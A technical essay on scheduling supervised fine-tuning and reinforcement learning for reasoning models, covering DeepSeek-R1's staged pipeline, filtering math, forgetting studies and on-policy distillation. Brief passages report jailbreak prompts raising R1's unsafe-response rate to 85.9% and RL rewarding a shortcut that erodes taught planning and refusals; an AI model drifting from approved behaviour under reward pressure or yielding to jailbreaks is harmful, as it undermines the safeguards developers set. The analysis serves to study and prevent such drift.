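Dev3 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from Dev2's weights. Guo and colleagues report in the supplement to their paper that they fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base for both SFT stages. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, also describes retraining the base model at this point. Secondary accounts leave this unclear. The Vector Institute's explanatory page, *DeepSeek-R1*, lists four successive stages of fine-tuning from the base model and mentions no restart.

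Dev3 could therefore learn from Dev2 only through the text Dev2 wrote. Most of Dev2's reasoning ability seems to have transferred, because Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on both AIME and Codeforces. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a study of reasoning across languages, reports a similar effect. Average accuracy was 46.3% with ordinary SFT and 71.5% with RL. SFT on samples from an RL-trained model reached 66.8%, which captures about four fifths of RL's advantage over ordinary SFT.

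On C-Eval, the model scored about 86% after each SFT stage and about 92% after each RL stage, so it may have lost the first RL gain in the restart and learned it again.

Other pipelines keep the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop that it attributes to Alibaba's Qwen team:

$$\pi_k^{\text{SFT}} \leftarrow \text{SFT}\big(\pi_{k-1},\ \text{correct samples from } \pi_{k-1}\big), \qquad \pi_k \leftarrow \text{GRPO}\big(\pi_k^{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

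Here each SFT stage starts from the model that the last RL stage produced, so behavior that the new data doesn't affect stays roughly as RL left it. Restarting from a model saved before the first SFT stage discards that behavior, good or bad. Restarting helps if RL caused damage that nobody noticed and that doesn't appear in the sampled text. But if the developer taught refusals in the first SFT stage and leaves them out of the second dataset, a restart removes them even if RL hadn't harmed them.

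### What the filter lets through

After a restart, the approved behavior survives only if the filter puts enough of it into the new data. Suppose the RL checkpoint follows the approved plan in a share $p$ of its samples. If the filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the samples that follow the plan and a fraction $b$ of those that don't, the plan's share of the SFT data is

$$q = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

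In other words, the filter multiplies the odds of an approved sample by $a/b$.

*LightReasoner* (2025) describes the common form of rejection sampling as keeping every response whose final answer is right. Suppose only 5% of a checkpoint's responses still contain the plan. If responses with and without the plan are equally likely to be correct ($a = b$), the plan will also appear in 5% of the SFT data, and the next SFT stage would teach the model to skip it 95% of the time. If responses with the plan are correct 60% of the time and those without it 80%, the share in the SFT data falls to 3.8%.

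A filter that also rejects 90% of the unapproved samples raises the share from 5% to about 34%, so most of the examples still lack the plan. To reach 90%, the filter would have to be 171 times as likely to keep an approved sample as an unapproved one.

A perfect filter gives 100%, but it leaves too few examples. If each sample has a 5% chance of following the plan, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%, so the other 44% of prompts yield no examples. If only half of the approved samples are also correct, the share of prompts with a usable example falls to 33%. Reaching 90% of prompts would take 45 samples each, even if every approved sample were correct.

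These figures assume that the model plans equally often on every prompt. If the rate varies between prompts but has the same average, coverage is lower, and the missing prompts are mostly those on which the model has almost stopped planning, where it most needs examples. The developer could have another model rewrite correct responses for these prompts, as DeepSeek did for its cold-start data.

Filtering is much easier before the behavior has become rare. If the checkpoint still plans in half of its samples, the same 90% filter produces data with the plan in 91% of examples, and 16 tries almost always include an approved one. This favors shorter RL stages. Over several rounds, a filter that multiplies the odds of planning by ten just offsets RL stages that divide them by ten, so a developer needs to measure how much each RL stage erodes the behavior before deciding how strict the filter should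 be.

### What else separate stages offer

Pausing after an RL stage lets the developer check how RL has changed the model before any of its outputs become training data. The developer can read samples, notice that the model has begun to skip plans or switch languages, and change the next dataset accordingly. The developer of a joint run can also inspect the imitation examples in advance, but can't tell from them which new habits the reward will produce.

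*Learning What to Learn* (2026) makes this inspection systematic for small reasoning models. After RL, its method selects failed responses with a recognizable gap in reasoning and finds the earliest error in each. It uses each diagnosis to create three kinds of SFT example: identifying the error, repairing that step, and solving the problem again concisely. These examples are added to the data for the next SFT stage, which is followed by more RL. The method looks for reasoning failures, but the same procedure could look for the first point where a response departs from its plan.

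People can inspect only a small fraction of R1's 804,745 SFT examples, which average about 5,355 tokens each and total about 4.3 billion, so automatic rules must handle the rest. Readers and rules can also miss a plan that looks right but has no effect on the answer. Detecting such a plan requires tests like Wang and Zhang's swap.

Separate stages also let the developer choose settings for each objective. DeepSeek started SFT at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, about 17 times the $3 \times 10^{-6}$ it used for RL. In the second RL stage, it lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher values made the output incoherent. A combined update normally uses one learning rate for both gradients, so the mixing weight has to make up for the difference.

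Starting with SFT can also make successes frequent enough for RL to learn from. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, only 15% of groups of 16 contain a success, and the rest give GRPO no successes to compare with failures. At a success rate of 20%, 97% of groups contain at least one. DeepSeek used SFT as a cold start for R1 to avoid an unstable early phase of RL, although R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn without it.

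*ORION* (2025) gives a clearer example of SFT preparing a model for RL. Its SFT stage taught models to reason in a compact symbolic format, but they lost some accuracy. RL then recovered most of that accuracy while lengthening responses by only a few hundred tokens. When the developers applied the same RL method directly to base models, training became unstable and collapsed. The models kept the symbolic format through RL, but the developers also limited response length, which discouraged a return to longer reasoning.

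Rebuilding the data took DeepSeek relatively little compute. Guo and colleagues report that creating the SFT datasets took 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together. The 5,000 hours don't include the annotators' time, and a stricter filter would need more samples.

Outside DeepSeek, the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar loop for an image-and-text model. One round of rejection sampling followed by a second RL phase raised the average mathematics score from 60.37 to 62.24, compared with direct RL on the same dataset. The gain may have come only from the additional training, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model kept a format or refusal behavior it had been taught.

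### ReLIFT's short blocks

Alternation doesn't need stages of thousands of updates. ReLIFT, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, switches to SFT for a single update whenever enough hard questions have accumulated. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and GRPO updates it as usual.
2. If every response to a question is wrong, the method obtains a solution from a stronger model or a human expert, checks its final answer, and stores it in a buffer.
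3. When the buffer holds a full batch, the model takes one SFT step on those solutions, with a small added term that keeps its output from becoming too narrow.
4. RL resumes until the buffer fills again.

How often SFT steps occur therefore depends on how often the model fails. Suppose each RL step uses 128 questions and the buffer holds 64. A model that fails completely on a quarter of the questions gets an SFT step after every two RL steps, and one that fails completely on 5% gets one after every ten. Ma and colleagues used solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written in advance. ReLIFT scored higher on average than their joint-mixing and SFT-then-RL runs, while a version with an SFT step after every RL step collapsed.

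Like HPT and LUFFY, ReLIFT would not correct a model that stops planning but still gets the answer right, because questions it answers correctly never enter the buffer. A developer could instead check samples for the plan and run SFT on anchor examples whenever the planning rate falls below, say, 95%. This would keep the pauses short and begin repairs while approved samples are still common. However, the check would have to work reliably throughout training, and a developer who had such a check could use it as a reward.

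### No repair after the last stage

If R1's final 1,700 steps of RL weakened the model's planning or refusals, no later SFT stage would restore them. Joint mixing avoids this problem because imitation continues until the last update.

A developer could end with SFT instead, but would give up whatever the last RL stage adds. If DeepSeek had stopped at Dev3, its model would have had a Codeforces rating of 1746 instead of 2029, and an IF-Eval score of 78.1% instead of 83.3%. DeepSeek could also have run a third SFT stage on samples from R1, but some scores might have fallen, as they did on C-Eval and SimpleQA after the second SFT stage.

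DeepSeek relied on rewards to protect the model's behavior in the last stage. It kept the language reward and added helpfulness and safety rewards, which it limited to 400 steps. This worked well on the benchmarks, where only three of the 21 scores that Guo and colleagues report fell between Dev3 and R1. Two fell by 0.2 points, and C-SimpleQA fell from 66.9% to 63.7%, possibly in part because the safety reward made the model decline more questions.

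A safety reward at the end of a staged pipeline does not guarantee robust refusals. In DeepSeek's own tests, without the external filter that its online service uses, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of risky questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the testers added jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. These tests compare finished models, so the difference could come from the SFT data, the final RL stage or the long reasoning itself.

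The developer can also make a behavior last longer by setting it more firmly before the final RL stage. In the one-decision model from the previous section, let $o = p/(1-p)$ be the odds of planning when that stage begins. With small, plain gradient steps and no penalty, the number of updates before planning falls to half of the responses is proportional to

$$o + 2\log o - \frac{1}{o}$$

This is about 108 for a model that starts at 99% and 13 for one that starts at 90%, so the first model lasts about eight times as long under the same reward. When nearly every response includes the plan, RL rarely samples one without it and so has little chance to reinforce the shortcut. A model trained on the 34% dataset from the filter example would probably start this stage below half. The last SFT stage therefore needs the strictest filter, even if that means drawing many more samples per prompt. If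 the final RL stage has to be long, the developer can add an imitation term to that stage alone.

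## The case that the source of the training data matters more than the schedule

Joint mixing and staged alternation differ in when the model learns from supervised examples. A third view holds that the source of those examples matters more than the timing. It rests on the claims that a model forgets more when training moves it further from where it started, and that text sampled from the model itself moves it less than outside text. If both claims are right, either schedule can preserve existing behavior when the examples come from the model, but both risk eroding it when the examples come from elsewhere.

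### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, using a reward based only on success and no KL penalty for the GRPO models. The SFT solutions came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, IF-Eval and a programming test.

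Comparing a single run of each method could mislead, because a low learning rate makes any method both learn less and forget less. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and the old ones. With RL, the old scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, improving on the new task lowered the old scores, most sharply in mathematics. The search allowed 80 combinations of settings for SFT and only ten for RL, so poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain the difference.

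To find out what predicts forgetting, they needed far more runs than language models permit, and turned to a small image network. It labels handwritten digits, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all good answers to a picture of a 4. Like many language tasks, this has several acceptable answers. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against

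$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one, and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. The curve was the same for RL and for two different SFT labelings, and it explained 96% of the variation. In the language models the same measure explained 71%.

A developer can compute this divergence without any data from the old tasks. It runs in the opposite direction to the usual KL penalty, so it grows without limit as the model's probability of writing a plan that the starting model usually writes falls toward zero, whereas the usual penalty levels off.

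Two further runs on the image network separated the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. In one, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that stay closest to the starting network's outputs while always being correct. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In the other, they ran SFT on labels from an RL-trained network, and the result matched that network on both tasks to within noise. Supervised training can therefore retain as much as RL if its labels follow the right distribution, at least in a network this small.

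### Why a model's own samples move it less

Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's advantage through rejection sampling. Suppose a model $p$ answers a prompt correctly with probability $s$. Removing the wrong answers from the model's own distribution gives the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ of any distribution $q$ that always answers correctly, and that divergence is $-\log s$.

If the model is right half the time, that distance is 0.69. Now suppose 95% of its correct responses contain a plan, and a developer instead trains it on outside solutions that never contain one. Even if those solutions otherwise resemble the model's own correct responses, the distance rises to $-\log(0.5\times0.05)$, or 3.69, and the model stops writing plans. Training on its own correct responses would have kept plans in 95% of its responses.

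For an idealized class of models, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a success-or-failure reward also ends at the closest policy that always succeeds. Neural networks generally fall outside that class, and the result seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a rewarded shortcut replaces planning. If a model plans 99% of the time and is right in 60% of responses with a plan and 80% of those without, the closest always-correct policy still plans 98.7% of the time. But the model can reach that policy only if it learns to get every planned response right. If planned responses keep failing more often than unplanned ones, RL keeps rewarding the shortcut, and planning continues to fall.

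RL also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To test whether this explains the difference in forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry task using only correct answers freshly sampled from the models themselves, which amounts to SFT on on-policy data. These models forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. Models trained on outside text with a method that also lowered the probability of wrong answers forgot about as much as those trained with ordinary SFT.

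### How fresh the samples must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. The SFT examples were correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the changes for the two larger models, in percentage points.

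| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IF-Eval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IF-Eval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

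Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IF-Eval.

This is surprising if one thinks of RL as minimizing reverse KL, which can leave part of the target uncovered. Chen and colleagues tested this with a target made of two bell curves, an old peak for existing abilities and a new peak for the new task. A model with a single peak has to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL, so SFT, which minimizes forward KL, forgot slightly less.

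When the model began with two peaks, however, reverse KL forgot less than forward KL. Reverse KL moved the second peak onto the new target and left the first nearly intact, while forward KL drew probability away from the first and cut its overlap by 0.12. A language model probably resembles the two-peak case more, because it already has many ways of responding. But reverse KL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues placed the new target further away.

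They also varied how recently the model had written its training text. In Self-SFT, the initial model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the model then trained for two passes on the correct ones. By the rejection-sampling argument, this data is as close to the model's own distribution as correct data can be, yet forgetting was severe. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU this way lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's text. In Iterative-SFT, the model wrote new responses at the start of every pass. When trained this way on IF-Eval or MMLU, the two Qwen models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting.

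One possible explanation is that repeated training on a fixed set of samples fits the model to those particular responses rather than to the distribution they came from. Whatever the cause, forgetting depends on both the source of the text and how often the developer collects new text, which is part of the schedule.

Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between forgetting and the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues propose. The divergence separates RL from SFT well but is a poor guide to which SFT runs forget more. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MMLU, for example, Self-SFT produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on outside text produced a larger divergence, 9.2, but a smaller loss, 11.9 points.

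Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (*TMS*) approximates fresh data without a reward or verifier. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) save ten checkpoints during one ordinary SFT run and sample a response to each prompt from every checkpoint. They then return to the initial model and train it on about three quarters checkpoint samples and one quarter original examples. They had, however, filtered the original examples for correctness.

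Ordinary SFT cut Qwen2.5-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 80.5 to 42.7. Trajectory-Mixed Supervision kept the score at 79.2, close to GRPO's 80.2, and did about as well as SFT on the trained tasks. Training only on samples from the initial model gave a score of 51.8, and training only on samples from the finished SFT model gave 45.2.

Oddly, a mixture of checkpoints does much better than the earliest or latest checkpoint alone. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the samples staying close to the model as it changes, but the mixture also contains up to ten different responses to each prompt, which makes any one of them harder to memorize. Testing ten samples per prompt from a single checkpoint would distinguish between the two explanations.

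### Consequences for the two schedules

Most of the 2025 mixing methods look risky on this view. SRFT, LUFFY and the others that share a training set of DeepSeek-R1's solutions train on another model's text throughout, and that text stays off-policy even when mixed with on-policy RL samples. Rejection-sampled SFT starts much closer to on-policy, provided that the model being trained wrote the samples. *DeepSeek-R1* met this condition only in part, because it used its rejection-sampled data to train a model restarted from the base. Even without a restart, the samples become less on-policy as training changes the model, and the Self-SFT results show that two passes over them can be too many.

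A joint-mixing developer can use the model's own text as well. Suppose that at every step the developer keeps the fresh samples that pass a filter for the approved behavior and adds an imitation gradient on those. If $f(y)=1$ for a response that passes, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,f(y)=1\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\theta}\big(f(y)=1\big)$$

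so imitating these samples is the same as rewarding the log-probability of passing the filter. For a model that plans with probability $p$, the pull on the log-odds of planning is $1-p$, as strong as the pull from a stored example. But once plans are rare, most groups of samples contain none to imitate. Stored examples are then most useful, even though they are the furthest from what the model now writes.

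### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids this choice between the model's own text and outside guidance. The student, which is the model being trained, writes a response, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In the form that several developers use, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

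If the probability of opening with a plan is 0.3 for the student and 0.9 for the teacher, a planned opening gets an advantage of +1.10 and an unplanned one gets −1.95. Because each token gets its own advantage, the method can make a good plan more likely and the arithmetic error that follows it less likely. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a review of models that handle text and images, describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO.

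On average these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. They work much like the KL penalty from earlier sections, with the teacher as the reference model and no outcome reward, and they share its weakness: the pull toward a behavior is small when the student rarely samples it. With a teacher that plans 99% of the time, the pull on the log-odds of planning is 0.091 when the student plans in 1% of responses, but only about 0.001 when it plans in 0.01%. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a small model for engineering tasks, uses forward KL instead. It compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each point in the student's own text, and groups all other tokens together. In the one-decision example this keeps the pull at 0.98 or more in both cases, because the student doesn't have to sample a plan to learn that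 the teacher gives planning a high probability.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student, which makes the method a way to undo forgetting.

### Recovering skills lost between stages

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open-weight model, says that training on one objective after another could steadily degrade earlier skills. To recover those skills, the developers ended the pipeline with on-policy distillation. The final checkpoints of the preceding stages served as teachers, and the prompts came from those teachers' RL training sets. DeepSeek-R1's staged pipeline lacked a final repair step of this kind.

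NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models show why such a repair is needed even when RL uses only fresh samples. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) presents RL as resistant to catastrophic forgetting, with later stages rarely harming what earlier ones taught. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) qualifies this, reporting that abilities drifted even though training was fully on-policy, with a single update on each batch of samples. On-policy data limits how far the model moves per unit of reward, but the reward still determines the direction of the change. Training on verifiable instructions could harm performance on open-ended requests, and some RL stages shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics.

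The researchers placed a distillation stage in the middle of the RL sequence. The mathematics teacher was the initial SFT checkpoint, so the stage could restore skills that the model had learned in SFT and that RL had weakened. In a separate mathematics-only test, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

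On ArenaHard's difficult requests, 52 distillation steps raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RL on human preferences reached 80.7. This comparison somewhat overstates distillation's advantage, because the preference teacher must first be trained with RL. In the full pipeline, four more RL stages followed distillation, so distillation could not repair any damage they caused.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also describes a merged RL stage, which trains on science questions, tool use and structured output in the same batches. No skill goes unrewarded long enough to fade, and the developers saw no decline on their benchmarks. Merging rewards is analogous to mixing imitation into every RL step, but it protects only the skills that some reward measures. The team still kept long-context training separate, because scores on unrelated benchmarks fell when they mixed other tasks into it.

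Xiaomi's developers went further in separating skills. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), they describe training a specialist for each domain, mostly with RL, and then distilling the specialists into one student on the student's own samples. By default they add the outcome reward to the teacher's signal:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

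This is joint mixing with a teacher's scores in place of written examples. In the one-decision model with $\alpha=1$, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a shortcut worth 20 points of accuracy would lower planning from the teacher's 99% to 98.8%. With the KL penalty at $\beta=0.03$, it fell to 11%. The protection depends on the teacher, though, because a specialist that stopped planning during RL would teach the student to stop too.

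The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it rose from 89.3 to 94.1, against the teacher's 93.9. But on BrowseComp, a test of web research, it reached 45.4, while the best teacher scored 51.7. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best teacher for that task was the student itself before distillation. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* reports that the later MiMo-V2.5 also includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers to limit drift. The writing result suggests that such a copy may not preserve every ability.

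The practice has spread to very large models. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers used more than ten teachers and compared the student's full distribution over tokens with the teachers' at each step, which removes the noise of judging only the token the student sampled.

### What closeness leaves unprotected

A model that stays close to its earlier version also keeps that version's faults, such as a habit of inventing references that a correctness filter doesn't catch. Khan and colleagues warn that training on a model's own checkpoints can propagate harmful or biased behavior. Removing such a habit may require outside examples or a new reward, and training is then meant to move the model some distance from its earlier version.

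A small overall shift can also include the loss of almost all of one approved behavior. If planning falls from 99% of responses to 1% and nothing else changes, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ rises by about 4.5. When Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with GRPO, the divergence was 34.9, and the model lost less than one point on other tasks. If their divergence figures are for whole responses, which seems likely given how large they are, this loss of planning would account for only about an eighth of that total.

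A drop in refusals is even easier to miss, because the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues recommend and the KL penalty are both computed only on prompts for the new task. Adding one dangerous request per thousand prompts would hardly help, because a fall in refusals from 99% to 1% would raise the average divergence by only 0.0045, even though the divergence on the dangerous requests alone would be 4.5.

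## What theory predicts about forgetting under each schedule

In practice, the data source and the schedule usually change together, but a mathematical model can hold the examples fixed and vary only the schedule. Such models predict forgetting whenever training optimizes one objective for long enough without another. It is less clear that mixing both objectives into every step avoids the trade-off between them.

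### A plan and a shortcut

In the one-decision model from earlier sections, $p$ is the planning rate and $z$ is its log-odds. If, for example, the shortcut is worth $\Delta = 0.2$ of reward and the mixing weight is $\lambda = 0.1$, joint mixing settles at $p = \lambda/\Delta = 0.5$.

Now give staged alternation the same 1:10 ratio of imitation to reward, with one unit of SFT for every ten of RL. With small steps, during an RL stage, $dz/dt = -\Delta p(1-p)$, and during an SFT stage, $dz/dt = 1-p$. If the model swings between $z_0$ and $-z_0$, integrating gives the time each stage takes:

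$$t_{\text{RL}} = \frac{4z_0 + 2(e^{z_0} - e^{-z_0})}{\Delta}, \qquad t_{\text{SFT}} = 2z_0 + e^{z_0} - e^{-z_0}$$

For a swing between 95% and 5%, $z_0 = \log 19$, so RL takes about 248 time units to remove the plan and SFT takes about 25 to restore it. RL takes exactly ten times as long as SFT for any swing, so the same balance of imitation and reward produces a different cycle for each block length.

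| RL block | SFT block | Planning rate after SFT | Planning rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 248 | 25 | 95% | 5% |
| 50 | 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 56% | 44% |

Shorter blocks make the planning rate swing less and keep it closer to the 50% that joint mixing reaches. With long blocks, the released model's behavior depends on which stage came last. In the 248-unit case, the model plans 95% of the time if training stops after SFT and almost never if it stops after RL.

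RL erodes planning slowly at first, taking 92 units to lower it from 95% to 80%, then only 65 to lower it from 80% to 20%. A developer who checks early in a stage and sees little change could easily underestimate how much planning will decline by the end. SFT restores planning quickly at first and then more slowly, taking about 4 units to raise it from 5% to 50% and another 21 to reach 95%.

Both schedules can reach the same reward in this example. A joint run with $\lambda = 0.19$ also settles at 95%, and because only $p$ varies, it earns the same reward as a staged run that stops at 95%. The advantage of joint mixing in this model is that the planning rate doesn't depend on when training stops.

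### When one model can satisfy both objectives

A schedule can waste training only if the model can change in more than one way. A model with two parameters, for example, can be drawn as a point on a plane. If the settings that satisfy the SFT objective form one line and those that satisfy the RL objective form another that crosses it, the point where they cross satisfies both. Joint training moves the model toward that point. A long SFT stage moves it to the nearest point on the SFT line, and a long RL stage moves it to the nearest point on the RL line.

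Each switch then undoes part of the previous stage's work, but less each time. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the lines, the distance from the SFT line at the end of an RL stage shrinks by a factor of $c^2$ per round. At $c = 0.5$, each RL stage ends a quarter as far from the SFT line as the previous one did. At $c = 0.9$, it ends 81% as far, and cutting the distance by 90% would take about 11 more rounds.

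Alternating supervised and RL stages can reach the same solution as joint training if the objectives are compatible and there are enough rounds. This requires each stage to start from the previous stage's final parameters, which DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage did not do.

### A proof that two long phases can fail

The most developed theory of this problem concerns preference learning. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, combined SFT with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_\ell$, and minimizes the average of

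$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_\ell\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\ell\mid x)}\right)$$

This makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. Let $w$ be the weight a developer places on DPO, with $1-w$ on SFT. Fernando and colleagues measure a model by its gap, meaning how far its weighted loss lies above the best achievable:

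$$G_w(\theta) = w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\big[w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big]$$

For any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are datasets for which $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ steps of SFT provably leave a gap that does not shrink toward zero as $T$ grows.

Their proof uses a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two prompts, each with two possible responses. Raising $\theta$ makes the target response to the SFT prompt more likely. Lowering it makes the chosen response to the DPO prompt more likely. The labels don't contradict each other, since the prompts are different, but both answers depend on the same parameter. The two losses are

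$$f_{\text{SFT}} = \log(1+e^{-\theta/2}), \qquad f_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+e^{5+\theta/2})$$

and with equal weights the best compromise is $\theta = -5$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$. The DPO phase lowers $\theta$, with a gradient that fades as DPO succeeds. By the time SFT begins, its target response has become very unlikely, so the SFT gradient is strong. For long enough phases, SFT moves $\theta$ back at least as far as DPO moved it away, and $\theta$ ends at or above zero, where the gap exceeds 0.25.

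With the opposite order, the usual concern for reasoning models is that RL weakens what SFT taught. The same example covers this order if the SFT model serves as the DPO reference and $\beta = 1$. At $\theta = 0$, the SFT target has a probability of 50%. SFT raises this probability, and DPO then undoes the SFT updates in reverse order. If both phases use the same step size and number of steps, the probability returns to exactly 50%, however long the phases are.

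But on the way back, the model passes through the best compromise, so a developer who stopped the last phase at that point would have had no gap in this example. The theorem therefore rules out relying on two long phases of equal length, but not a staged schedule whose developer measures both losses and stops in time. It also covers only one switch, not the repeated rounds in the two-line example.

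### Why random switching works like mixing

As a remedy, Fernando and colleagues propose ALRIGHT, a form of step-level alternation. At every step it picks DPO with probability $w$ and SFT with probability $1-w$, then updates the model on that objective alone. The expected gradient is

$$w\,\nabla f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,\nabla f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

which is exactly the gradient of the weighted sum. On average, therefore, random switching takes the same step as joint mixing. The gap after $T$ steps is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, if the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 steps to a million lowers this bound by about 85%.

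However, random switching adds noise. If $g_{\text{DPO}}$ and $g_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two gradients at a given step, choosing between them at random adds a variance of $w(1-w)\|g_{\text{DPO}} - g_{\text{SFT}}\|^2$. This variance is largest when the gradients are large and point in opposite directions, which is when a developer most needs a steady compromise. If the step size is small, the noise averages out over many updates.

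The bound depends on both losses being convex, or bowl-shaped, so that downhill steps lead toward the best compromise. They are convex in the paper because the model's features are fixed and training adjusts only how it combines them into an output. This isn't generally true of a language model whose internal layers also change. Because mixing takes the same average step as alternating in short stages, but with less noise, the theory distinguishes both schedules from two long stages but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

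### What happened in Llama-3-8B

Fernando and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on instruction-following examples written by GPT-4 and on human preference pairs, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The sequential run did SFT before DPO. They compared it with a weighted sum of the two objectives (Mix), ALRIGHT, and MAXRIGHT, a method that updates whichever objective currently has the larger weighted gap. GPT-4-Turbo compared the models' responses to test prompts from the preference dataset with that dataset's chosen responses. The ratios in the table are epochs of SFT to epochs of DPO, or the equivalent weights on the two objectives, and all other figures are percentages.

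| Method | Win rate, 3:1 | Win rate, 2:2 | Win rate, 1:3 | MMLU, 3:1 | MMLU, 2:2 | MMLU, 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Mix | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

Mix and ALRIGHT pursue the same objective on average, so the differences between them, up to 6.4 points on win rate and 3.2 on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, give a rough idea of the noise. The sequential run's win rate is 19 to 31 points lower than the other methods', a gap far larger than the noise estimate. Its MMLU scores differ from theirs by less than 3 points and are sometimes higher, so the MMLU results don't support a ranking.

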